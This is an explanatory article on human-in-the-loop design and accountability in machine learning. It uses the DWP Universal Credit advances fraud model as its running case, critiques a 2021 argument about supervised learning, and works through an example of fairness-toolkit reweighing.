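# Human-in-the-Loop Design and Accountability in Machine Learning

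## What a human in the loop is, and what accountability requires

A human in the loop is a person whose contribution a computer system needs before it can produce a result or act on one. The phrase is common in machine learning, where software derives a rule from past examples instead of following one a programmer wrote. It covers both the doctor who must confirm a diagnosis that a model suggests and the worker who labels thousands of images for the model to learn from. A human *on* the loop watches a system that runs by default and can correct or stop it. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to human on the loop as confidence in the systems grows.

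Public bodies and companies often point to the human in the loop when someone asks who answers for a system. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, says that under its policy a final decision to deny a payment "always involves a human agent" (PublicTechnology, *DWP amends personal data guidance*, 2023). Whether that makes the department accountable depends on what the agent can see and change, and Miguel Sicart, Irina Shklovski and Mirabelle Jones criticized such designs on this point in 2021. It also depends on who can demand an explanation, and from whom.

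### The pipeline and the people in it

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) divides the machine learning pipeline, the sequence of steps behind a system, into data generation, model building, evaluation and deployment. It stresses that important choices are made far beyond model building. A model used by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) illustrates this. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance on their first payment. DWP paid 1.4 million of these advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024 to 2025, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model* fairness assessment. Some requests are fraudulent, and the model has scored requests for risk since around 2022.

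The pipeline starts with the choice of problem, before anyone collects data. Someone decided that predicting which individual requests are fraudulent was a sensible way to cut losses, and that decision was open to argument. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department's most senior official later told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years and that wider improvements in controls had prevented far more fraud.

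People also shape a model through its data and labels. The barristers' magazine Counsel describes a model that DWP trained on its records of past fraudulent claims. A record of fraud normally exists because an official investigated a claim and found fraud, so officials were labelling the training data, probably without thinking of it that way. If they had scrutinised some groups more closely than others, the labels would pass that imbalance on to the model, and a person reading a single score could not detect it.

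In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its scores separate the labelled frauds from the other claims as well as possible. People then choose a metric and test the model against it. A model can have a low overall error rate and still wrongly flag honest applicants in one group twice as often as in another, so the choice of metric can determine whether the model passes. In DWP's *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis*, officials weigh a measured disparity against model performance, fraud risk and operational safeguards.

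Deployment also requires a threshold score, above which requests go to DWP staff for review. A lower threshold catches more fraud but delays more honest claimants. An agent examines each referred request and grants or refuses it, and the claimant can appeal against a refusal. After deployment, the department repeats its fairness checks and monitors whether referrals delay legitimate payments.

People typically enter such a pipeline when they label data, choose a metric, review an output or hear an appeal. These positions carry very different powers. The agent can grant or refuse the request on the screen, but other people label the data, set the threshold that sent the request there and decide whether to look for fraud by scoring claimants at all. Much of what the model does also happens without anyone reviewing the individual score. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put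 Millions' Rights at Risk*, a campaign group's attack on the department, reports that the model profiled around a million people in one year and alleges that it is biased. Over three years, agents refused about 7,000 of the requests it flagged.

### Where the loop comes from

Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced the phrase "human in the loop" to American military engineering. The earliest published use they found is in a 1958 report from the Naval Research Laboratory, part of a body of work on the precision and stability of missile fire control. Engineers there treated the person as a component, but one that was hard to model because people change their behaviour to suit the task. Two of them, Birmingham and Taylor, wrote in 1954 that the ideal was to demand no more of the operator than of a simple amplifier. The same literature also had people monitoring machines for safety.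 Anderson and Fort think the two roles conflict, because engineers try to replace a human component but an overseer is supposed to stay.

In the following decades, the loop was a real piece of engineering. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, recalls a phase in which researchers modelled the whole closed circuit of communication, decision and control with the operator inside it. In the 1970s, Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues developed supervisory control for undersea robots. Such a robot has sensors, motors and a computer, and can act alone for short periods under restricted conditions, while a distant person monitors it and occasionally operates or reprogrammes it. For example, a robot arm removing a nut from a bolt turns the nut, pulls, and measures the resistance. If the force exceeds a level that the operator set, the nut is still on the thread and the arm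 turns it again. The operator monitors readings from the arm, sends commands back to it, and can take over at once with a control stick.

Later users of the term often no longer meant a circuit. Anderson and Fort found that by 1993 machine learning researchers were using "human in the loop" for people who train an algorithm, and that other authors used it for anyone involved in any way. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI defined it as the capability for a human to intervene in every decision cycle of a system.

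Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that most decision systems now in use contain no loop for a person to be in. They distinguish between information loops and control loops, which the phrase "in the loop" conflates. In an information loop, someone passes on news to a colleague and normally expects no action. In a control loop, which is Sheridan's kind, instructions travel back to the signal's source. A benefit decision lacks that return path. Information arrives from the claimant and from old fraud files, and the decision goes out to a bank account, but nobody expects it to flow back and adjust each of its sources. They use "humanwashing", on the model of "greenwashing", for language about human involvement that puts a system in the best light and leaves out the uncomfortable facts.

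Their complaint is about more than vocabulary, because adding a person does not reliably improve the outcome. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Performance fell in decision tasks but rose in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two also reduced performance when the AI was better than people, and improved it otherwise. This evidence concerns accuracy, and a department might want a person present for other reasons, such as giving a claimant someone to talk to. But it undercuts the assumption that adding a reviewer makes a system safer. How common humanwashing is remains unknown. Wilson and colleagues offer no count, and propose surveys and fieldwork among the people whom others describe as "in the loop".

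Wilson and colleagues allow one exception, interactive machine learning, in which people's feedback improves the model over repeated rounds. Ordinary retraining seems to belong there too, which makes the "no loop" claim a little too sweeping. If DWP retrained its model every year on what its agents had found, their refusals would become new labels and reach the model some months late. Wilson and colleagues' reply that nobody designs learning loops to provide oversight still applies, because agents would have no way to dispute the current year's scores even though their findings would influence the next year's.

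### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by what would happen without the person. If no decision could be produced, the involvement is constitutive and the person is in the loop. If the system would produce its decision anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the involvement is corrective and the person is on the loop. They compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. On an older scale of automation, which ranks systems by how much authority the machine has, the two can be only one step apart. On one level the computer acts if the human approves; on the next it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. The screens may look similar, but for Baum and Laux the first level is a gate and the second is a switch.

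Corrective involvement also varies in timing. A supervisor may watch decisions live and stop one before it takes effect. An auditor may read last month's decisions and have the threshold changed, which helps only future claimants. An official may also set limits before the system runs and revise them with experience. Baum and Laux call these modes synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory.

By this definition, a person who must click "approve" before anything happens is in the loop, even if they don't read the case. A reviewer with 200 approvals to complete in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest form, which degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Moving the person onto the loop saves time but relies on their vigilance, which decays.

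Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) reviews research that found automation bias and complacency among operators who keep full formal authority. In one experiment, Green and Chen (2019) gave participants pretrial case files with and without an algorithmic risk score. Baum and Laux cite this experiment as evidence that such scores can change people's decisions and sometimes make them worse or less fair, even though the decision is formally theirs.

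For these reasons Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone with systematic preparation who can consciously monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce the risks it creates. Oversight in this sense is always corrective. Someone who must approve each case is part of the process and therefore badly placed to supervise it. This is partly true by definition, since an agent who reads each case closely and refuses to approve the bad ones stops harm just as well as someone who can switch the system off. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they regard the combination as a design problem. They suggest adding an independent overseer higher in the organisation, or software that shows the agent where their judgement differs from a separate benchmark.

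By this test, the DWP agent is a gate for refusals, because no refusal happens without a person, but the model makes referrals alone. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* record, the member of staff who handles the case receives no risk rating and isn't told that the model referred it. DWP lists this among its safeguards, and it makes sense as a guard against automation bias, since people can't defer to a score they can't see. But agents who don't know that a model picked their cases also can't notice if it keeps picking the wrong ones. Within DWP, oversight of the model therefore has to come from whoever runs the fairness assessments.

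Other designs require human review at the same point but give the reviewer more information and control. *AllotNet* (2026) proposes a model for allocating humanitarian aid that may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone. The reviewer also sets the weights used to rank cases and can ask why a case received its result. The model was validated on a synthetic population, so we don't yet know how aid workers would use these powers. Although the system can't reject anyone, it still determines the order of the queue, which matters a good deal to families at the end of it.

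### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, called accountability "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against". He wanted a meaning narrow enough that a researcher could check whether accountability was present, so he defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is at issue. The actor owes an account to the forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body, or perhaps an interest group.

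The actor must be obliged, formally or informally, to explain and justify what it did. The forum must be able to ask about the information it has received or whether the conduct was legitimate, and to pass judgement. It must also be possible for the actor to face consequences. Some scholars would leave out this last condition, but Bovens includes it because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He prefers the word "consequences" to the stronger "sanctions" so that the definition includes ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress.

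DWP's model is part of at least two such relations. When the permanent secretary wrote to MPs about the savings, the actor was the department, the forum was Parliament, and the subject was the model as a whole. When a claimant appeals, the subject is one payment. The human in the loop belongs to the second relation. This agent can tell claimants why they were refused, but not why they were picked out, because the agent was never told.

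Several neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with accountability:

- Transparency supplies a forum with information, but publishing a document does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it. DWP publishes a record of its model, and withholds the frequency and scale of use under an exemption in freedom of information law.
- Responsibility concerns whose task something was, or who brought it about. An official can be responsible for a threshold and never have to justify it to anyone.
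- Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. It is one form that consequences can take, usually in front of a court.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from participation. Consulting claimants before launch may improve a system, but they give advice in advance and don't judge the result afterwards. He admits that the distinction is less clear in practice, because officials who expect hard questions later tend to adjust their plans. *Two Concepts of Accountability* attributes the remaining confusion to the use of "accountable" as praise for an official who behaves openly and well. An official can have that virtue even if no forum can hold the department to account.

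Identifying the actor is also hard. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, because so many people work on a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top, or pursue individuals. With an automated system, the easiest individual to find is the last person who handled it.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure over which he or she had limited control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's use, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

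Madeleine Clare Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Newspapers reported human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running.

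Her second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could not work without them, and control passed to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours watching automated systems. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so lowering the nose set it off again. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots also put the focus on the pilot, because an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, which leaves the pilot as the only part that can fail.

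Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands in a certain rapid sequence. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians could tell something was wrong only from patients' reports of pain. She expects crumple zones mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

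Her cases illustrate a mechanism but cannot show how often it operates. They concern public blame, mostly in the American press, and she leaves legal liability aside. Benefit decisions also differ from crashes because the harm emerges slowly, one household at a time, which may give investigators the time they had with the Therac-25. But like the operators at Three Mile Island, the DWP agent acts on partial information about what the system has done, and the refusal is still the agent's decision.

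## The 2021 argument that fixed points leave the loop morally unchanged

The DWP agent deals with the model only through referred requests, a point of contact the department chose. In *Can Machine Learning be Moral?*, Sicart, Shklovski and Jones (2021) argue that putting people into a system in this way does not make it ethically accountable. Shklovski and Sicart presented the paper in a talk titled *Ethics* at a workshop on human-centred AI at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The paper has only two pages of text and one of references, but it reaches the sweeping conclusion that only one of the main kinds of machine learning is ethically defensible.

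That kind is supervised learning, in which the algorithm learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as past claims marked "fraud" or "not fraud". In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the algorithm sorts them by whatever regularities it detects. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward.

### The argument step by step

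Sicart and colleagues do not number their premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Human judgement is biased, so developers have turned to methods that need fewer people in training.
2. These methods do not make a model neutral. If no one exercises moral judgement during training, no one can answer for what happens there.
3. Developers have tried to restore accountability with human-in-the-loop tools. These tools put people at predetermined places, leave their moral role unspecified and limit what they can question.
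4. Human ethical agency therefore has no effect in the loop.
5. Supervised learning needs people to understand the data and create the labels, and sorting cases into categories is a moral act.
6. Supervised learning is therefore the only defensible kind, provided that the people who label treat the work as a moral task.

The argument concerns AI Fairness 360 and the What-If Tool, which help developers examine how a model treats different groups, and LIME, which explains individual outputs. Resolving one of its three complaints about these tools would not resolve the others.

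The complaint about predetermined places applies to a developer who opens a fairness tool after training, when other people have already settled the model's purpose and labels. The complaint about moral roles applies once the tool shows, for example, a large gap between two groups. The developer might adjust the model, report the gap or refuse to release the model, but the tool does not specify which of these is the developer's job. Another complaint is that "there are limits to what can be questioned and how". A developer may be free to replace one fairness metric with another but have no way to ask whether a benefits office should score its claimants.

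From this, Sicart and colleagues conclude that "human ethical agency does not have an effect in the loop". They propose moving moral reflection into training, when people select the data, classify it and review the accuracy of the results. Responsibility would lie with those who label the data, as a teacher is responsible for creating the conditions in which students learn. This would make machine learning slower and more expensive. They argue that mass labelling through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, would undermine this approach, because "there is no ethical ML without ethical labor". They left the detailed requirements for later research.

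### Agre and Birhane

The idea of labelling as a reflective practice comes from Philip Agre, who earned a doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. Agre (1997) described a field whose researchers prized formalisation above everything else. They turned an idea into a precise mechanism and judged it by whether the resulting program worked. They gave symbols in their programs names such as REASON and GOAL, though the symbols were only loosely connected to human reasoning. They rarely examined the field's assumptions, and they tended to think that critics had missed a basic technical point.

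Agre's remedy was a "critical technical practice". On Northeastern University Library's page *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, he asks practitioners to do both design and critique. In *Reflective HCI Workshop*, Mateas (2003) quotes his wish that this practice should "embrace the impossibility of foundations" and not model itself on conventional engineering. In *Making AI Philosophical Again*, Masis (2025) reads him as treating AI as philosophy in mathematical form, with metaphors and assumptions inherited from particular historical circumstances.

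Agre also observed that system designers often start by representing the activities of the place where the computer will be used. In a benefits office, somebody has to decide what counts as a claim, a household or a fraud before there is any training data. Labellers then apply these definitions thousands of times, so labelling is a reasonable place to look for hidden assumptions.

But Agre was writing about people who design systems, and he openly described how much freedom he had needed. A fellowship paid for his first five years of graduate study, and MIT let promising students follow odd interests, which in his case included phenomenology and literary theory. Someone who sorts images for a few cents each has no such freedom and usually can't redesign anything. Sicart and colleagues see part of this problem, so they demand ethical labour, but they don't specify what authority a labeller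 would need.

Their other source is relational ethics. Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, contrasts a rationalist tradition, which seeks detached and general knowledge, with traditions that start from people's relations with one another. These include Black feminist thought and ubuntu, a sub-Saharan philosophy in which a person comes into being through others. She argues that work on a system should begin with the people it harms most, because their experience makes them better at recognising the harm. Data scientists should also keep definitions of fairness open to revision and understand why a pattern exists before using it to predict. She adds that classification changes society, since a category makes some ways of living look normal and others deviant.

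A developer who follows Birhane would ask not only whether a dataset represents everyone, but also what the tool is for, who benefits and who is harmed. According to the summary of her point in *Five views on the foundations of data science*, *fixing* bias assumes that there is one correct answer to restore. A fraud model could flag every group at the same rate and still be a tool for watching poor people. This is the best support for the complaint about limited questions, because a fairness metric cannot capture an objection to the tool's purpose.

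But Birhane's work fits poorly with the conclusion. She wants practitioners to move away from building predictive tools, and supervised learning is a standard way of building them. She even illustrates machine learning with a neural network trained on labelled faces. She also warns that categories treat complicated lives as fixed and hide the political reasoning behind them. Careful labelling might reduce these problems but couldn't eliminate them. And she gives authority to the people a system harms, whereas Sicart and colleagues give responsibility to the people who label. Their classroom analogy makes the labeller the teacher and the model the student, with no role for someone affected by the system, such as a benefit claimant.

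### Where the argument breaks

The weakest step is the inference that agents have no effect because the questions they can ask are limited. An agent who can't question the model can still grant a request that it wrongly flagged, so that a family gets its money. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a case that gives a rough measure of this effect. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to flag people for possible fraud. The system sent them questionnaires in mailboxes that they often didn't check, charged them with fraud and, if they failed to respond, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. No official took part. A later audit found that 93 percent of these findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a person had reviewed the case.

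This was not an experiment, so the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest. Even so, such a large gap is hard to reconcile with the claim that people in the loop change nothing. The 44 percent also shows that reviewers can remove many errors and still leave a terrible system running.

Sicart and colleagues' claim is about *ethical* agency, so they may accept that a reviewer catches mistakes by the system's own standard and deny only that the reviewer can act on a moral objection to the standard itself. This narrower claim is more plausible, but whether it is true depends on the organisation. If reviewers' objections reach the person who sets the threshold, and that person has to respond, the reviewers' moral judgement does have an effect.

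A fixed place is not a fault in itself. An appeal court can hear a case only at a fixed point in the legal procedure, usually after someone else has decided, but it can strike down a rule and so change thousands of later decisions. Someone may have much less influence if officials invite them to comment at every stage but don't have to reply. A fixed place can also help claimants, who need to know where to go and when to expect an answer.

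The proposed alternative also has a fixed place. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives data labelling as a simple form of human-in-the-loop machine learning, alongside marking an email as spam. Other people choose the stage at which a labeller works, and usually write the list of categories too. If predetermined places make human agency ineffective, they should do so here as well.

Sicart and colleagues present the tools as a repair for methods that took people out of training, but developers mostly use them on supervised models. To calculate how often a model wrongly flags honest claimants in each group, for example, a developer needs labels that record who was honest. The paper's complaints therefore apply mostly to the one method it endorses, and any fault in the tools can't simply be the absence of labelling.

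Supervised learning demands little reflection from the people who supply its labels. The case records of DWP investigators became labels, and the training would have worked just as well if none of the investigators had heard of machine learning. Other methods leave room for moral judgement. In reinforcement learning, whoever writes the reward decides what counts as success, and Sicart and colleagues themselves list that decision among the ethical problems.

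They also offer no empirical evidence. They interviewed no users of the tools and tested no group of reflective labellers, so it is unknown whether such labellers would produce a more accountable model. It would be harsh to hold this against a short workshop paper that calls its own proposal radical. Its complaints about unspecified roles and limited questions still hold even though the larger argument fails, and other researchers have since developed both.

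### Nine reasons to have a person there

Crootof and colleagues, three American law professors, found that policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what they want that human to do. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator notices something an algorithm does badly, adds a person who does it well, and expects the combination to have the strengths of both. The result may just as easily combine human slowness with the machine's inflexibility. They set out nine roles for the human so that policymakers can choose more deliberately, and one person may fill several of them at once.

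| Role | What the person is there for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To catch errors, allow for circumstances or counter a bias | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient is a Jehovah's Witness |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | To give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | An official explains why a prisoner will not get parole |
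| Dignitary | To show respect for the person whom the decision concerns | A human being decides a matter that could change someone's life |
| Accountability | To bear moral or legal responsibility | A physician makes the final decision after software recommends a treatment |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody did something about the risk | A reviewer's presence satisfies a checklist |
| Friction | To slow the system down | A trader must approve each high-speed trade |
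| Warm body | To preserve a human job | A driver stays at the wheel of an automated truck |
| Interface | To help others use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result |

The powers a person needs depend on their role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while a person who justifies a decision needs insight into how the system reached it but doesn't need the power to change it. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may legitimately bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these, the person may be what Elish and Tim Hwang called a "liability sponge", who is there to absorb blame and needs no power to do so.

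By these standards, the DWP agent has a corrective role in single cases and only part of a justificatory one. The department's assurance that a human agent takes part in every refusal fits almost any row of the table. The agent could be there to correct errors carefully, to show the claimant respect, or merely as a stand-in. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are now stand-ins, although they have no count.

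Organisations may also misdescribe the human's role. Professionals who want to protect their jobs tend to argue that their presence improves accuracy, whether or not it does. Roles can also conflict, for instance if a human decision shows more respect but contains more mistakes. Crootof and colleagues would have rulemakers state the intended role or require designers to state it. Designers who defended their description well would face lighter scrutiny, and those who refused to give one could be fined. Crootof and colleagues doubt that any designer will admit to employing a "liability sponge", a person whose role is to absorb liability.

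This list of nine roles does much to answer the complaint that no one specifies the human's job, but less to address the problem of limited questions. Crootof and colleagues define the human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular decision because regulators tend to think that way, though they acknowledge that the definition is misleading. A person could fill most of the nine roles perfectly and never get to ask why the system exists. This is partly why they want regulators to govern the whole system instead of the individual inside it.

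### How much a person's answer can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models these systems as *oracle machines*, a concept from computability theory, the study of what step-by-step procedures can calculate. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. Here the developers write the program and the person is the oracle. Despite the name, the person needn't be right or even consistent. Developers turn to a person because they have no rule of their own for answering the question.

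Only *real queries* count, meaning questions where different answers lead to different sets of possible results. Asking an agent to type an opinion into a box isn't a real query if the set of possible results is the same whatever the agent types. The option to stop the program doesn't make a query real either.

This gives three main arrangements. Here *x* is the information that goes in, and *f* is the person, who turns a question into an answer.

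- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The result is *g*(*x*), which depends on the input alone, and the person can only let it through or stop it. A navigation program displays one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
- In *endpoint action* there is one real query, at the end, and the answer is the result. The program works out a question *h*(*x*), and the result is *f*(*h*(*x*)). The driver sees the fastest route, the most economical one and one with plenty of fuel stations, and picks.
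- In *involved interaction* there are several real queries, possibly with no limit set in advance. The first answer, *a*₁, can affect the next question, which depends on both *x* and *a*₁, and so on. A driver enters that she wants to visit her sibling. The program asks when she is travelling and what she has to bring, and may end by suggesting the train, or a date closer to the sibling's birthday.

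Mathematicians call the first of these a total function, the second a many-one reduction and the third a Turing reduction. Now suppose that the navigation program always asks the same 20 yes-or-no questions before it shows a route. Because no answer affects a later question, the program could instead calculate a route for every combination of answers, 2²⁰ or 1,048,576 in all, and let the driver choose at the end. Chiodo and colleagues therefore treat such a program as only slightly stronger than endpoint action, although it looks like involved interaction. They point out, however, that a real driver can answer 20 questions but can't compare a million routes.

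The complaint about predetermined places therefore applies mainly to the questions after the first. Designers lose little by fixing where the first question comes, but they lose more if they also fix every later question, because a person's answers then can't open a new line of enquiry.

A DWP agent who grants or refuses a referred request performs an endpoint action. A clerk who could only release or hold a sum the computer had calculated would be doing trivial monitoring. The formal model fits benefits less well than driving because it counts a halted program as having no output, but a claimant still has rent to pay when someone halts a payment.

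Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each real query gives the person a chance to notice a fault or bring in a value that the developers left out, and shows a little of what the program is doing. They argue this from the structure of the arrangements, not from an experiment. They recognise that repeated questions can tire people and that many exchanges can hide superficial engagement. For example, a program could ask a person to add one and one. Their model covers systems in use and leaves out human input to training and development, so an agent might answer a hundred questions about one claim without ever reaching the training labels.

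To explain why such arrangements fail in practice, they sort the causes into five groups:

- the machine, for example an input that its developers didn't expect
- the workflow, which may give people too little power or time
- the interface, including outputs that no one can understand
- the person, who may be tired, biased towards the machine's suggestion or afraid to object
- outside circumstances, such as unreasonable laws or a poor safety culture.

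The groups come largely from one author's ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, and from workshops at three other companies. Developers there repeatedly called a problem "human error" and therefore not theirs. The consultations are a good source of examples but can't show how common each kind of failure is.

A fatal crash in March 2018 involved all five. A self-driving Uber test car detected a pedestrian crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The developers had not programmed the software to recognise a jaywalker, and it spent about four seconds misclassifying her. It first warned the human driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. The driver had had no task for 19 minutes and was looking down, allegedly at a phone. Chiodo and colleagues class this as trivial monitoring. They report that the driver bore the criminal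 and civil liability while the company escaped it, an outcome that fits Elish's crumple zone well.

Chiodo and colleagues also identify a trade-off in repeated interaction. It leaves a record of questions and answers that makes a decision easier to explain, but the longer the record, the harder it is to tell which answer or calculation caused the harm. They call this trade-off unavoidable, and it may be for anyone seeking a single culprit. It matters less to a forum of the kind Bovens describes, which can hold an entire organisation to account. A department that designed the exchange between agent and program can answer for the whole exchange, even if it became complicated.

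### Four questions and four scopes

Bovens's definition of accountability and the surviving complaints of 2021 suggest a test for any system with a human in the loop: who may ask questions, what they may question, who must answer, and what consequences can follow. The answers may differ a great deal depending on the scope of the question, and the advance on Universal Credit shows why.

The narrowest scope is a single output. A claimant refused an advance can dispute the decision, and somebody has to reconsider it, which can lead to a payment. If the claimant wins, the same model still assesses the next person with similar circumstances.

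A setting such as the threshold or the fairness metric affects many people at once. If the department lowered the threshold and twice as many honest people had to wait for their money, each would see only their own delay. To challenge the threshold, someone would need figures for thousands of requests, and whoever controls it would have to show that the extra fraud caught justified the extra waiting.

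Other questions concern the labels and categories. If officials had recorded honest mistakes as fraud, the model would learn to flag people who make mistakes, perhaps because they struggle with forms. A different threshold would change how many of these people it flagged, but it would still confuse mistakes with fraud. To fix that, someone would have to correct the records and retrain the model. The reflective labellers of Sicart and colleagues could help here if they had the power to change the categories as well as apply them.

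The widest scope covers the system's purpose and use, including whether to score claimants at all. MPs came close to this question when the department reported the model's savings to them, and Parliament could have pressed for the model's withdrawal. An appeal about one payment is a poor place to object to the system's purpose or use.

A wide scope doesn't guarantee much accountability. A consultation may invite the public to question a system's purpose without obliging anyone to reply, while an appeal on a narrow point can get a claimant paid. At DWP, MPs can raise broader questions than claimants can, although only the claimants' questions have a firm consequence. The threshold and the labels fall between these two cases, and the officials who assess their effects work for the department that uses the model.

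## Fairness toolkits: AI Fairness 360 and the What-If Tool

Fairness toolkits are software that helps developers measure differences in how a model treats different groups, and some also offer ways to reduce those differences. The 2021 critique named two. IBM's AI Fairness 360 compares groups across a whole dataset and can change the data, the training or the predictions to reduce the differences between them. Google's What-If Tool is mainly for exploring a finished model, one case or one threshold at a time.

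### Choosing a metric and a correction

A session with AI Fairness 360 begins with a table of past cases. Suppose a benefits office has records of 100 requests for an advance, and its staff checked each one and labelled it honest or fraudulent. The user first identifies the *protected attribute*, the column that divides people into the groups to compare, such as sex or race. The user then states which group is privileged, meaning it has historically had a systematic advantage, and which label is favourable to the person who receives it, in this case "honest".

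Then the user picks a metric. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, describe a first version with more than 70 of them, because "there is no one best metric relevant for all contexts". Some choice is unavoidable, since no model can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Two of the simplest metrics compare how often each group receives the favourable label:

- *Statistical parity difference* is the unprivileged group's rate minus the privileged group's rate. It is 0 when the rates are equal.
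- *Disparate impact* is the unprivileged group's rate divided by the privileged group's rate. It is 1 when the rates are equal.

Suppose 60 of the 100 people belong to group A, the privileged group, and 36 of them have the favourable label, "honest". The other 40 belong to group B, and 12 of them have that label. The rates are 0.6 and 0.3, so the statistical parity difference is −0.3. The disparate impact is 0.5, which means people in group B were half as likely as those in group A to be labelled "honest".

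A user can calculate both figures from the records before any model exists, or later from a model's predictions. Other metrics compare the predictions with the recorded labels. The *equal opportunity difference*, for example, is the gap between groups in how often the model predicts the favourable label for people whose recorded label is favourable. The *average odds difference* averages this gap with the same gap among people whose recorded label is unfavourable.

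If the result looks bad, the user can choose one of nine correction methods. The choice depends largely on what the user is able to change:

- Before training, a user with access to the data can alter it. One method gives some cases more influence than others, and another edits the features and labels themselves.
- During training, a user can alter the learning procedure. In *adversarial debiasing*, a second model tries to guess each person's group from the first model's predictions, and the first learns to be accurate while making that guess harder.
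- After training, a user who has only a finished model can alter its predictions. *Reject option classification* takes the cases about which the model is least certain, and gives the favourable outcome to the unprivileged group and the unfavourable one to the privileged group.

The user then calculates the metric again and compares it with the first result.

IBM also built a web demonstration for people who don't write code. In early designs, visitors chose a dataset, one or two protected attributes, and one of up to five metrics. Bellamy and colleagues found that this overwhelmed even people who knew AI, because they weren't yet equipped to make those choices. In the final version, visitors choose one of three datasets and see results for five metrics, with coloured bands showing which values count as fair or biased. This is sensible for a demonstration, but it lets newcomers see whether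 a model passes before they learn the reasons for those thresholds.

### Reweighing, worked through

*Reweighing*, a method Bellamy and colleagues took from a 2012 paper by Kamiran and Calders, gives some cases more influence than others. It assigns a weight to each combination of group and label so that group and label are statistically independent in the weighted data.

If they were unrelated, the share of people with a given combination would be the share in that group multiplied by the share with that label, P(group) × P(label). The actual share is P(group, label). The weight *w* has to turn the second into the first:

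*w* × P(group, label) = P(group) × P(label)

Dividing both sides by the actual share gives the formula:

*w* = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

In the benefits office's records, 48 of the 100 people have the favourable label, so P(favourable) is 0.48 and P(unfavourable) is 0.52.

| Group and label | People | P(group) × P(label) | P(group, label) | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
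| A, favourable | 36 | 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| A, unfavourable | 24 | 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312 | 0.24 | 1.3 | 31.2 |
| B, favourable | 12 | 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192 | 0.12 | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| B, unfavourable | 28 | 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.208 | 0.28 | about 0.74 | 20.8 |

The weighted rate of favourable labels is now 0.48 in both groups (28.8 out of 60 in group A and 19.2 out of 40 in group B). Statistical parity difference has gone from −0.3 to 0, and disparate impact from 0.5 to 1. In training, a mistake about an honest person in group B now counts twice as much as one about an honest person in group A.

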